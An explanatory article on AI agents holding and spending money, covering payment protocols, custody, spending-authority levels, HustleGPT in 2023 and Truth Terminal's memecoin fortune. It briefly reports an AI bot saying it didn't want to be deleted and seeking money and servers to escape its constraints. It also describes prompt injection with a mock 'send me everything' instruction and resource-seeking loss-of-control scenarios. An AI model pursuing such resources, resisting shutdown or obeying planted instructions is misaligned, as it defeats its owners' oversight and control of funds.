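# Documented cases of AI agents holding and spending money

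## What it means for an AI to hold and spend money

Since 2023, developers, companies and researchers have given AI systems money to use. They did so to get publicity, profit from a token, create a product to sell, or see what the systems would do. Some systems received a crypto wallet, some a budget and a shop to run, and some a bank account or a payment card. The practice has since reached consumers. *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (Bonk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's ChatGPT gained a Wallet feature that lets its AI agents make purchases for the user. Saying that an AI "has" money can mean that the law treats it as the owner, that it can move the money, or only that its name is on the account, and news stories often don't specify which.

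AI safety researchers follow these cases because money is easily converted into other resources. An agent with money could rent computers to run itself or more copies of itself, hire people for jobs that software cannot do alone, such as signing a lease, and buy advertising and goodwill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists permission to start financial transactions among the features of a deployment that affect how severe a loss of control could be. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026), a survey of the two fields, restates a theoretical worry that an agent might seek money without being told to, because more resources help with almost any goal. Scenarios in which an AI accumulates wealth on its own start from this idea.

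### From text to payment

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT takes in text and produces text. On its own it can describe a purchase but not make one. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, memory and a loop, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a new prompt for each. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on how to halt such systems, distinguishes agents from chatbots by their direct access to tools, which lets them take actions that a chatbot would only describe. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and procedures is called the scaffold, or by some engineers the harness. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "harness" and describes the loop as gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. Some definitions of an agent are narrower, such as the one in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research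 Priorities* (2026), which includes "little to no human oversight". It is better to leave that condition out for cases that involve money, because the amount of oversight is what is in dispute.

Suppose an agent has the job of buying printer paper. Its developer has written a payment tool, and the scaffold gives the model a description of this tool, which requires a recipient, an amount and a reason. To buy the paper, the model outputs a short structured request, known as a tool call, with those fields filled in (the stationer, $24, paper). No money moves until the scaffold has checked the request against any rules the developer wrote and passed it to a payment service with the card number or key, which may never have been in the model's input. The scaffold then returns the reply, "paid" or "declined", to the model as text, and the loop continues.

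People can put a limit, a log or a human check between the model's output and the money. The model's input is also a weak point, because anything the model reads can influence the request it makes. When the crypto exchange Coinbase launched a tool to "give any agent a wallet", the crypto critic Molly White, in *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material*, posted a mock instruction telling any AI that read it that it would get the best possible return by sending her everything. The joke imitates a real attack called prompt injection, in which someone plants text in an agent's input and the agent treats it as an instruction.

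The scaffold can send a payment by card or by blockchain. For card payments, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) specifies what each party does. In the first of AP2's *Flow Examples*, where the user is present, the agent fills a cart and the merchant signs the checkout. The user reviews the details on a trusted screen and confirms with a fingerprint or similar proof. Her cryptographic key then signs two mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. The firm that holds the card details verifies the payment mandate and issues a token, a stand-in for the card that works only for a narrow purpose. The agent gives the token to the merchant, who compares the mandate with the cart before charging. If the user plans to be away, she signs "open" mandates beforehand that set constraints. The agent later signs the specific purchase with its own key, and the merchant must verify that the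 purchase falls within the constraints. Visa's arrangement with OpenAI, announced in June 2026, also uses card tokens that work only for one specific agent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*.

Paying over a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, takes fewer steps. The scaffold signs a transfer, and the computers check the signature and update the ledger. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce by AI agents, describes a protocol called x402 that builds this into ordinary web traffic. A site answers a request with the code for "payment required" and machine-readable instructions, and the agent pays and repeats the request, without setting up an account first. No bank can reverse the transfer afterwards. However, most payments of this sort use stablecoins, tokens whose value follows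 the dollar, and Allen and colleagues note that the issuers Circle and Tether can freeze theirs and do so when sanctions require it.

### Custody

Custody means holding the key, card or account login, regardless of whose name is on the wallet. *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a bulletin from staff at the SEC, the US securities regulator, explains that a crypto wallet stores private keys, not coins. A private key is the secret number that authorises payments from the wallet, and whoever knows it controls the funds. Nobody can change or replace the key, so an owner who loses it loses the money permanently. Anyone can send money to the matching public key, which works like an email address.

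An agent's private key may be in a file on the developer's server or with a wallet company that signs on request. Some systems split the key among several parties, and *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes one design in which they sign jointly without ever assembling the whole key in one place. Trusted hardware can in principle keep a key secret even from the machine's owner. Without such protection, nobody can show that no copy exists. A developer who generated the key on a laptop before passing it to the agent can still sign with it a year later, and the signature will look the same as the agent's. Bank accounts and cards are easier to trace to a person, because somebody passed the bank's identity check, and that person can log in and cancel the card.

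A plain private key gives its holder full control of a wallet, with no way to grant only part of it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls this a poor fit for agents and recommends delegated authority instead, with spending caps, time limits, lists of permitted recipients, human approval above a threshold and emergency revocation. These limits should be enforced as close to the wallet as possible, so that they hold even when the software that runs the agent misbehaves.

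### Four levels of spending authority

Spending authority is what the agent may do with the money. It has four levels, and a hypothetical choir that needs a rehearsal hall can illustrate all of them.

1. The agent may propose a payment. It compares three halls and writes to the treasurer that the church hall wants a deposit of $90. She pays from her own bank app, or she doesn't.
2. The agent may pay after approval. It fills in the transfer, the treasurer's phone shows the amount and the recipient, and the money leaves when she taps "yes".
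3. The agent may pay within a limit that others can revoke. The treasurer puts $200 a month on a card that works only for halls and sheet music. The agent books and pays while she is asleep. She reads the statement on Sundays and can freeze the card whenever she likes.
4. The agent may pay with sole control. A member sets up an agent that creates its own wallet key on hardware nobody can read, and the singers send their fees there. If the agent books a hall in the wrong city, the choir can complain to the hall. It cannot stop the next payment or get the rest of the fund back.

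In practice, some arrangements fall between levels. A treasurer who approves forty payments without reading them is nominally at the second level, but has less control than at the third because there is no cap. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which sorts agents by the role left to the user, lists "meaningless approvals" as an open problem when the user's role is to approve actions. The Visa arrangement combines the second and third levels. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), users would set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements, while Visa would deal with fraud and refunds. Banks still worry about agents buying the wrong item and customers claiming they never authorised the purchase (Fortune, 2026).

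Mao and colleagues use a similar scale, from advisory through supervised and delegated to fully autonomous. They count an agent as fully autonomous if people set its goals and constraints but do not oversee individual transactions. An agent can meet this definition even if its developer keeps a copy of the key and could quickly empty the wallet. A claim that an AI has money of its own requires the stricter condition of sole control.

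Allen and colleagues list the idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous among the industry's misconceptions, a point that companies selling wallets for agents tend to skip over. They distinguish intelligence autonomy, the ability to act on one's own perception and learning rather than on fixed rules, from execution autonomy, which is resistance to tampering and shutdown. A wallet provides automation, because the software can now pay without a person approving each step, but it provides neither kind of autonomy. Conventional financial systems can offer the same automation.

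### Whose money it is

Under current US law, an AI agent has no legal personhood, cannot be sued in its own name and holds no legal title to assets, as commentary in Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* notes. It also cannot take on obligations or bear liability, according to the law firm Gamma Law in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, but They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*. So when a project announces that its agent owns a wallet, the owner is normally whoever set it up or funded it. People also bear the losses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, imagines a user who asks an agent to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars and loses it all when the agent mistakenly places a leveraged bet. Chandler Fang, founder of the start-up T54 Labs, told Lichtenberg that the financial system can handle such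 a transaction only by passing all the liability back to a human.

The account an AI agent uses can belong to a company rather than directly to a person. In 2026 the developer Justice Conder announced that an agent named Manfred had formed its own corporation, and posts under Manfred's name claimed it had a tax number, an insured bank account and a digital wallet. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* rightly hedges the story with "claimed" and "allegedly", since the claim that Manfred was the first agent to do this comes from Conder. Even if the story is true, the corporation would own the account, and the software would only operate it.

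Delaware may go further. *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a new kind of entity, the artificial intelligence company, which an AI agent would manage day to day and which could hold property and go to court in its own name. Nay, who runs Norm Ai, the company leading the work, and Patibanda-Sanchez, the Secretary of State, are both advocates for the plan. Each artificial intelligence company would still have a single member, either a person or an existing entity, with a duty to keep it adequately funded, and officials could suspend the company at any time.

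At the fourth level of authority, where the agent alone can use the key, legal title would be worth little to an owner, because a court cannot move crypto without the key. Allen and colleagues grant that it is also unclear whom the authorities could pursue when no human directs the transactions. But the agent still runs on somebody's machine, and often on a model that a company serves and somebody pays for. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) ties an agent to its key unusually tightly, deriving the weights of the agent's neural network from the key so that nobody can substitute another agent unnoticed. Even with this design, whoever operates the single host machine can halt or seize the agent.

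### Questions to ask of a case

An agent's real spending authority depends on who held the credentials, regardless of how the project was announced. It also matters who chose the goal. An agent that earns money after its owner told it to has followed an instruction, whereas one that began to gather money in the middle of an unrelated task would be much more worrying. The source of the funds matters too, because paying customers are evidence of skill in a way that a gift or a speculative bubble is not. Truth Terminal, a social-media bot, got its fortune from a grant and a memecoin (a crypto token with no business behind it).

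Human help behind the scenes is usually the hardest thing to establish. People may have packed the boxes, chosen the best of several outputs or restarted the software every night. The net result is simply revenue minus all costs, but publicity often mentions only revenue. For example, if an agent sold $1,000 worth of T-shirts in a month, and the shirts cost $550, the advertising $300 and the computing to run the agent $250, the business would have lost $100, even without counting the hours someone spent packing. It also matters who reported this information and what they stood to gain.

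How reliable a documented case is depends largely on the kind of record. A self-report, such as Conder's account of Manfred, comes from someone who has a stake in the story and chooses where it ends. People whose agents earned nothing in a week seldom write about it. A blockchain ledger is far harder to embellish, since it permanently records the amount, time and addresses of every transfer. But blockchains "make transactions transparent, not reasoning", as Allen and colleagues write, so a ledger doesn't show whether a model or its developer caused the signature. It also doesn't show who controls an address.

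Incident reports, written after money has gone missing, can be precise about how it happened. But they cover only failures, so they cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail, and the operator who writes one may prefer some explanations to others. Press accounts can offer even less evidence. Bonk (2026), in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*, reports that sources at several banks said agents had acted independently of users' instructions, a claim worth knowing about but very hard to check.

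In a field experiment, an agent runs a real business, such as a shop, with real customers. There is usually only one shop and no comparison, and the company that publishes the results may also have built the model and supplied the helpers. Comparative trials partly address these problems by giving several models the same sum under the same rules. But if each model gets only one trading run of a few weeks, the ranking may reflect luck in the market more than differences between the models.

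Safety tests let researchers repeat a situation hundreds of times and vary one detail, usually with simulated money. But the model may recognise that it is being tested, and Bengio and colleagues cite growing experimental evidence that some models can distinguish tests from real use. A training log, which records what a model did while its developer was still training it, shows behaviour that nobody staged for an audience, but outsiders see only the excerpt the developer chooses to publish.

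Two kinds of record of the same event are much stronger evidence than one. A ledger can confirm the income a developer claims, and server logs can show whether the agent's software requested a payment or a person signed it by hand. The evidence for the earliest experiments, in the spring of 2023, consists mostly of developers' uncorroborated accounts.

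## Self-reported experiments: turning $100 into a business with GPT-4 in 2023

On March 15, 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, Jackson Greathouse Fall, a designer in Oklahoma City, started a Twitter thread about it. Fall (2023) wrote that GPT-4 had $100 to spend and instructions to earn as much as it could, and that he would make whatever purchases it chose. The post drew about 20 million views in a few days, and hundreds of people copied the project, which Fall called HustleGPT. Fall used GPT-4 as a chatbot. It had no payment tool and could not open a website, so Fall handled all the money himself.

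### The prompt

*OpenAI GPT-4 users win followers by sharing how they’re using it* (Mollman, 2023) reprinted the prompt. In it, Fall told GPT-4 that it was "HustleGPT, an entrepreneurial AI" with $100, and that its only goal was to turn this into as much money as possible, as fast as possible, without doing anything illegal. As its human counterpart, Fall could deal with the physical world for it, and would do everything it said and keep it informed of the cash total. The prompt ended with "No manual labor."

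In an interview for Mercury's *How to use AI to bootstrap* (2023), Fall said that he and a friend had first tried a harsher prompt, which told ChatGPT to play a ruthless robot with no moral compass, and it had refused. The rule about manual labor came from the model's first plan, which Fall described on The Startup Ideas Podcast two days into the project. The model had proposed spending $50 on a lawnmower from Facebook Marketplace and printing some flyers, but Fall stopped it because he wanted to stay behind his computer.

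### Green Gadget Guru

With lawn care ruled out, GPT-4 proposed an affiliate site, which recommends other companies' products and earns a commission when readers buy them. Without the full chat log, it isn't clear who chose the site's subject. Fall said on the podcast that he had insisted that the model choose. But according to Entrepreneur's *A Guy Is Using ChatGPT to Turn $100 Into a Business* (2023), a republished Business Insider report, the model listed options such as kitchen gadgets and pet supplies, and Fall "went with eco-friendly products".

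GPT-4 first suggested the web address EcoFriendlyFinds.com, which would have cost $848. It then suggested a cheaper one, GreenGadgetGuru.com, which Fall bought for $8.16. Hosting cost $28 according to his thread and $29 according to Entrepreneur. GPT-4 also told him to spend $40 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements, which would bring the first day's spending to about $77. But the cash total Fall posted that night, $163.84, equals his own $100 plus $100 from an investor, minus only the address and the hosting. Either he hadn't yet paid for the advertisements or he left them out.

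Fall did much of the work himself. GPT-4 wrote a logo prompt for the image generator DALL-E. Fall, a branding designer, thought it was a bad idea but entered it word for word, then redrew the result in Illustrator. GPT-4 also specified the page layout and wrote an article about ten kitchen gadgets. Fall published the site on GPT-4's instructions while much of it was still missing.

On the second day, Fall raised the goal to $100,000. A freelance web developer offered to work for a share of the profits. Fall relayed the offer to GPT-4, which proposed 1.5% of revenue, with nothing due if the developer left within a year. The developer had been thinking of 2% but accepted. When CNN invited Fall for an interview, the model advised him to use the airtime to recruit a web designer and a writer.

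### Customers, investors and followers

Followers started offering money on the first day. One of them, known as MashedPotato, paid $100 for 4% of the revenue, according to Mercury. Fall soon reported another $500 for a 2% share, $1,378.84 in cash, and a company "currently valued at $25,000". That valuation is $500 divided by 0.02, and nobody had offered to buy the whole company at that price. By the same arithmetic, MashedPotato's deal valued it at $2,500. The site had sold nothing between the two deals, but Fall's audience had grown much larger.

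Entrepreneur and Mercury describe the $1,378.84 as money raised in a day. In Fall's thread it is cash on hand, so it includes his own $100 and any advertising income, minus his spending. Later claims were much higher. The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT* puts the investments he claimed after four days at about $7,800, and The Decoder mentions a budget of more than $7,000. But Mercury says Fall took no more funding after the first $1,378.84.

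Entry fees might explain part of the gap. Know Your Meme's *HustleGPT* records that Fall opened a Discord group with a $5 entry fee on March 17, and that it had 1,501 members two days later. If all of them paid, the fees came to about $7,500. This explanation is a guess, because none of these accounts shows how many members paid or how Fall recorded the money.

The income from customers was far smaller. Fall reported $130 in revenue on March 19, and the figure was still $130 when Mercury published its interview on April 17. Most of it came from promoted tweets and none from sales. Business Insider could not verify the sum. The one known buyer is the podcast's host, Greg Isenberg, who had met Fall in about 2014 and paid $65 for a tweet promoting a newsletter. If Fall counted this payment as revenue, half of the $130 came from an acquaintance.

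Subtracting the $77 of known spending from $130 would leave a profit of $53, before the cost of the GPT-4 subscription, the freelancers and Fall's time. But Fall was selling exposure to his Twitter audience, which came from his decision to post the thread. Within hours of the first post, a critic quoted by Know Your Meme objected that the thread "was not HustleGPTs idea and is apparently your main source of income". Mollman also treated the audience as the real gain. Fall's following grew from fewer than 4,000 to more than 96,000.

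The investors' money also kept the model from getting anywhere near its last $10. Fall said on the podcast that he had wanted to see it reach that point, when it would have to become "really scrappy". Instead, he worried about having to tell people who had sent "real money" that the robot had lost it.

### What became of the site

Fall had promised daily updates for 30 days, but they became less frequent, and on April 12 he announced that he would prioritize his other work over HustleGPT, according to The Hustle. Some followers accused him of grifting. The site still consisted of one article and placeholder text.

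Harrison Dupré, in *Remember That Guy Who Gave ChatGPT $100 to Start a Business*, describes product categories that all had the same picture of a green shirt and led to no products. When she returned some months later, the site showed only an error page. Fall had not posted since May, and he did not answer her latest questions. She could not find out whether the roughly $7,700 from followers ever went into the business. She thinks he wasn't malicious, but was a good salesman who went far more viral than he expected and then failed to follow through, which seems a fair reading of the record.

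### Advice with a person attached

HustleGPT tested GPT-4 as an adviser. It showed that in March 2023 the model could produce a plausible plan, find a cheaper web address when the first cost too much, and offer a developer terms that he accepted. The plan was ordinary, and The Decoder remarked that the model's later suggestions, such as selling software by subscription, were so broad that they hardly required an AI. To find out whether the advice was any good, someone would have had to follow a standard guide to affiliate marketing with the same budget and publicity, then compare the results.

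The experiment could not show autonomy because GPT-4 had the lowest level of spending authority, at which a system can only propose a payment. Fall had promised to obey it, but he held the card and had already rejected the lawnmower. He acknowledged on the podcast that the system was "perfectly incapable of taking any real action itself". A safety test in the same month examined whether GPT-4 could gain resources without such a helper. The experiment also could not show which models are better at business, because it was one run with one model. A 2026 trial examined that question by giving several models equal sums.

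### The people who copied it

*The HustleGPT Challenge* (jtmuller5, 2023) is a software developer's public list of people trying to build businesses with GPT-4. In late March 2023 it included 202 ventures, of which 27 had shown proof of making at least $1. A screenshot of a single sale or donation was enough. The 27 included Green Gadget Guru and the developer's own venture, ChatCode Tutor, which sold scripts for learning to program with a chatbot. The developer had reported "low traffic or zero sales" for ChatCode Tutor in an earlier post, *HustleGPT and a 1000 Star Repo* (AI Co-Founded).

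The list includes 12 eco-friendly ventures and 9 for pets, both niches that had come up in Fall's project. This suggests that the prompt gave some people similar ideas, although Fall thought it gave everyone different ones, and some people may have imitated him. Several of the ventures with revenue sold things to others caught up in the same excitement, such as a guide to GPT-4 and a page of advertising for HustleGPT projects.

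Taken at face value, 27 out of 202 is a success rate of 13%. There are several reasons not to take it that way:

- One dollar is less than the price of the subscription people needed to use GPT-4, so a venture could count as a money maker while losing money.
- The list covers about two weeks. Some ventures may have earned their first dollar later.
- People put themselves forward for it, and those with a sale had more reason to do so. The list marks only a couple of ventures as discontinued, presumably because people who drop a side project don't write in to report it.
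- Nobody knows how many people tried. The larger of two rival Discord groups had about 5,200 members in April, according to The Hustle, and the group itself, HustleGPT, reported over 6,250 after 60 days. If 5,200 people had tried and only those 27 had earned anything, the rate would be about 0.5%. Many members probably just watched.

This kind of selective reporting can make worthless advice look profitable. If 1,000 people follow a chatbot's business plan and 10 of them make $500 by luck, those 10 may post honest screenshots while the other 990 post nothing. A reader who searches for results then finds only successes.

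The copies are still a useful rough comparison, because most of the people behind them used a similar prompt but had far smaller audiences than Fall. Most had no revenue to show by the end of March, and Fall's own site had no product sales. This suggests that his money came from attention rather than from the business plan.

### A successor in 2026

When the podcast's host asked what GPT-4 lacked, Fall named the ability to act for its user. GPT-4 could write the code for a web page, but he had to log in, paste the code, test it and publish it. Agents can now do these steps themselves. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is the website of a company operated by an AI agent called Tally. Tally has $100 and 60 days to reach $10,000 in revenue. It chooses the product and the price, writes the site, posts on social media and replies to people. It works in scheduled sessions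 a few times a day, and its only memory between them is a set of text files.

A person still owns the business. That person set up the accounts, including the banking steps that an AI legally cannot take, and provided a prepaid card. The agent can therefore spend within a limit, which puts it two levels above GPT-4 in 2023. The site discloses that its kill switch, a file named STOP, works in the cloud only because the agent obeys it. The enforced limits are the $100 on the card and the narrow permissions of the agent's access keys.

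At the end of September 2026, the log for the evening of day 2 showed $0 in revenue, $0 spent, 24 visitors and no sign-ups. Two days is too short a time to judge a business. The product is a $39 playbook on how to run an agent like Tally, so the company, like several of the 2023 ventures, sells to people interested in the experiment. The log includes a warning that another AI-run business with similar kits still had no revenue after about 200 days.

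Announcing the target and end date in advance makes a failure harder to hide, and the project deserves credit for publishing zeros. But the log is still a self-report, now written by the agent on a site whose owner profits from sales. Fall's 30 days of updates also showed that an announced schedule guarantees little.

Other accounts from 2026 also report small sums. Operation Talon, a project in which one agent coordinates several others, had 21 products on sale by day 9 and had sold one, a $29 playbook on starting an AI automation agency. *I gave my AI agent a single instruction* describes an agent that was supposed to earn $100 from developer tools in 68 days and made $54. These posts show that some people publish disappointing results, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate either, because the number of attempts is unknown.

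Running an agent all day adds a computing cost that hardly mattered when a person did the work and the model only gave advice. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a post on the blog samiopenlife written in the voice of an agent, gives the agent's running budget as $30 a day. In 79 days the agent completed one paid job, a bot for a client, and earned $50, which covered less than two days of operation.

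## Case history: Truth Terminal's grant and memecoin fortune

Truth Terminal, a bot that posts on the social network X, became far richer on paper than any of these business agents, though it had no product. In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October a stranger created a memecoin based on one of the bot's running jokes, and people sent some of the coins to a wallet in the bot's name. Ten days later those coins had a market price of $1 million, and news outlets called the bot the first AI millionaire. Some people also wrongly reported that the AI had created the coin. The bot's developer, Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, decided which of its posts went out and controlled its wallet.

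### The bot and its training material

In March 2024, Ayrey set two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus talking to each other with no person in the conversation. He called these conversations the Infinite Backrooms. Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal*, an overview that relies heavily on Ayrey's interviews with the BBC and TechCrunch, counts more than 9,000 of them. In the conversations, the models made up a joke religion around Goatse, an obscene picture from the early web. Ayrey wrote a paper about the religion and credited Claude Opus as co-author.

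He then took a version of Llama, which Meta lets anyone download and modify, and trained it further on his conversations with Claude. TechCrunch reported that the training text also included the Goatse paper, brainstorming sessions and journal entries. The collection was small, "maybe 500 megabytes", Ayrey told Agnew in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. He also recalled that once the model had learned his writing style, it wrote that it didn't want to be deleted and felt sad when he turned it off.

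The bot's later posts about needing money and hardware are weak evidence that an ordinary model would look for money on its own. A model trained on one man's journals and his talks with another AI about machine-made religions will readily produce such posts.

### One draft out of many

The bot began posting in June 2024. Ayrey's descriptions of how it works contradict BeInCrypto's, which called it a chatbot that generates content "without human involvement". Lazar (2024) reports in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent Millionaire* that Ayrey filtered out racist posts and selected which posts by other people the bot would reply to. A year later Ayrey told the BBC that the bot could not tweet without his input. It read its feed and drafted replies. If a draft looked harmful, he asked for more options and picked the one that best matched what the model seemed to want.

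Ayrey told Agnew that he worked by selecting "branches". A language model can continue the same text in many different ways, so an operator can generate five continuations, keep one, and generate five more from there. After four rounds he has picked one path out of 625, and the model has written every word of it. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* reports Ayrey's claim that Truth Terminal "wrote all the tweets itself". That can be true even if he had a great deal of influence over what the public saw. The extent of his influence depends on the drafts he rejected, since he would have had far more by picking the funniest of twenty attempts than by removing an occasional slur.

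### The grant

Truth Terminal had only a few dozen followers at first, according to The Information. Then Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm a16z, followed it and began joking with it. In their public exchange, the bot asked for $10,000 to $15,000 for "ai tunings" and another $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security "in case I get locked up", according to Squiffs' *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*. Solana Compass adds that the bot also asked for hardware, technical support and a stipend for Ayrey. Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin, on July 9 according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reported that week that Ayrey had confirmed the payment.

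In October, after the memecoin had made the bot famous, Andreessen told a longer story on his firm's podcast. ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024) is an edited translation of the episode, so the details may have shifted a little. In his account, the bot imagined that it owned a bitcoin wallet, so Ayrey gave it one. It wanted to buy a server farm in a forest, with its own graphics chips, to break free of its constraints. Once the grant arrived, the bot was frustrated that it could not make pictures. It negotiated a $1,000 payment to Ayrey to connect it to an image generator, which left $49,000.

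The negotiation with Andreessen is well documented because it took place in public and a news outlet covered it the same week. The purchase of the image generator is not well documented. The claim comes from Andreessen, and Squiffs, Protos and Lazar, who all wrote about the grant that October, do not mention it. If the purchase happened, Ayrey was the seller and also controlled the buyer's wallet, so the payment would have been a blockchain transfer between two addresses he could sign for.

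Some of Andreessen's chronology is also wrong. He said the bot had been active for eight or nine months, which would put its first posts before the Infinite Backrooms conversations that inspired it. *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), the podcast's page, states that the grant "sparked" the bot's ambition to launch a token. But the ambition seems to have come before the grant. Squiffs quotes the bot pitching Andreessen a token to be sold only to people who had interacted with the bot enough, and International Business Times listed a token launch among the projects the grant was meant to fund.

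Andreessen said on the podcast that the grant amounted to sending the money to Ayrey, and a written statement in Coinspeaker's *Autonomous AI Bot ‘Truth Terminal’ Made Over $500K from $20K Investment* names the recipients as "truth_terminal and its creator Andy Ayrey". One of the podcast's two hosts recalled exchanging private messages with Ayrey for months, at first to find out whether the bot was real, and receiving chat logs from him as proof. Ayrey may therefore have done part of the persuading himself, depending on how many of those messages came before the grant.

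a16z later described the project more modestly. Its podcast page had called Truth Terminal an "autonomous chatbot". In June 2025, the firm gave Ayrey a grant from its open-source AI program, and *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) described his subject as "semi-autonomous agents".

### How people make and price a memecoin

Anyone can create a memecoin in a few clicks on Pump.fun, a website that issues tokens on the Solana blockchain, by choosing a name and a picture. At first, buyers get tokens from the site's own program, at a price that rises with each purchase. If they put in enough money, the token "graduates" to an ordinary trading pool.

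Kamat (2026) reports in *What Auditing 832,941 Pump.fun Launches Taught Me About Memecoin "Success"* that only 0.198% of the launches in her data, or roughly 1,650 tokens, graduated within 24 hours.

A memecoin has no earnings, so its price depends on what the next buyer will pay. News reports usually give its market value, which is the last price times the number of tokens in existence. If there are a billion tokens and the last trade was at $0.50, the market value is $500 million, even if buyers have put in only a small part of that sum. A single purchase at a slightly higher price can add millions to the market value.

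### A stranger creates GOAT

On October 10, 2024, an anonymous account replied to one of the bot's posts about Goatse with a link to a new token called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT. Ayrey said neither he nor the bot had created GOAT, and nobody has publicly identified the person who did. Protos traces how a false version of the story went viral, in which Andreessen funded an AI and the AI launched a coin.

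Accounts differ on how the bot came to promote GOAT. The Information reports that the bot hyped the coin immediately, without a prompt from Ayrey. Squiffs reports that traders who had already bought GOAT coaxed the bot into discussing it, until it posted an endorsement calling the token "a funny meme that has people excited". Ayrey told the BBC that he asked the model several times whether it backed the coin, got a yes each time, and then approved the tweet.

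These accounts can all be partly right. The bot's input included other users' replies, which the traders filled with talk of their coin. Ayrey complained that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling", meaning that every draft the model produced promoted a token. This was similar to a prompt injection, except that the traders planted their text in public. The traders' replies also weaken the evidence from Ayrey's repeated question, because a model given that input would probably have said yes however often he asked.

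The coins in the wallet were gifts. Lazar writes that a user invited the bot to post a Solana address so that people could send it GOAT, and the bot replied with one. By late October, the wallet held about 1.93 million tokens. Coinspeaker's headline that the bot made $500,000 from a $20,000 "investment" is therefore misleading, because $20,000 was an earlier market value of the donated tokens.

### The rise and fall of the price

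GOAT started with a market value of $4,000 and soon reached $19 million, according to Squiffs. On October 20 the price reached $0.52, which made the bot's tokens worth $1 million. The price then plunged because someone noticed a spelling mistake in one of the bot's posts and concluded that a human was writing them. Lazar points out that language models can make spelling mistakes too. The price recovered within days, and CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price* records a peak of $1.36 on November 17. By August 2026 the price had fallen 99% from that peak, according to Delta's *Goatseus Maximus goat*, which put GOAT's total market value at under $14 million.

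The table shows what the 1.93 million tokens were worth at each price. It leaves out any GOAT that the wallet gained or sold later.

| Date | Price of GOAT | Value of 1.93 million GOAT | Source for the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 20, 2024 | $0.52 | $1.0 million | Lazar |
| October 25, 2024 | about $0.70 | $1.35 million | Lazar |
| November 17, 2024 | $1.36 | $2.6 million | CoinMarketCap |
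| August 12, 2026 | $0.0138 | $27,000 | Delta |

The last figure is about half of what Andreessen had given.

Ayrey also had GOAT of his own. In October 2024, he posted that he held 1.25 million tokens that other people had given him, then worth more than $800,000. He said he had passed some on to friends and AI researchers and had not traded since the hype began, because he knew too much about how the bot worked to trade fairly. This was a sensible rule, but he still had a large financial interest in a coin whose most famous promoter, Truth Terminal, posted only what he approved.

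GOAT was soon a small part of the wallet's holdings. In another conversation, the bot had listed ideas for raising money and picked "Fartcoin" as its favorite. Unknown traders found the chat and launched a token with that name on Pump.fun, and Fortune (2024) reported in December that the token's market value had passed $1 billion. Other people sent the bot their own new coins, apparently hoping it would promote them. By January 2025 the wallet held more than 500 kinds of memecoin worth $43 million in total, according to CryptoRank. The BBC, citing data from the blockchain analytics service Dune, put the wallet's peak value in early 2025 at more than $66 million.

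### What the tokens would have fetched

These totals are paper values, the number of tokens times the last price. A large sale would bring in less because it would push the price down.

Suppose a trading pool holds 10 million tokens and $1 million. The price is the dollars divided by the tokens, or $0.10. Many pools follow the constant-product rule, which requires the number of tokens times the number of dollars to stay the same after every trade. Here that product is 10 trillion. Now a holder of another 10 million tokens, worth $1 million on paper, sells them all to the pool. The pool then has 20 million tokens, so it must have 10 trillion divided by 20 million, or $500,000. The other $500,000 goes to the seller, before fees. The price is now $500,000 divided by 20 million, or $0.025, so everyone who kept their tokens has also lost three quarters of their paper value.

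In general, a seller of s tokens receives y × s / (x + s) dollars. The share of the paper value that the seller actually gets is x / (x + s), so what matters is how the holding compares with the pool:

| Tokens sold | Paper value | Proceeds | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $100,000 | $90,909 | $0.083 |
| 10 million | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $0.025 |
| 90 million | $9,000,000 | $900,000 | $0.001 |

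No sale can bring in more than the $1 million in the pool. Splitting the sale into a hundred small ones doesn't raise that limit unless new buyers arrive in between.

For the GOAT holding alone, this effect was probably small. When the price was about $0.019, CoinMarketCap valued the money and tokens in GOAT's trading pools at about $1.4 million, or 7.64% of the coin's market value. If half of that was in tokens, the pools held about 38 million GOAT, and selling 1.93 million into them would lose only about 5% of the paper value. Lazar likewise thought in October 2024 that the bot could probably sell and keep a good part of the money. The greater danger was how other holders would react. A spelling mistake had already sunk the price, and news that the bot was selling its favorite coin would surely have done more damage.

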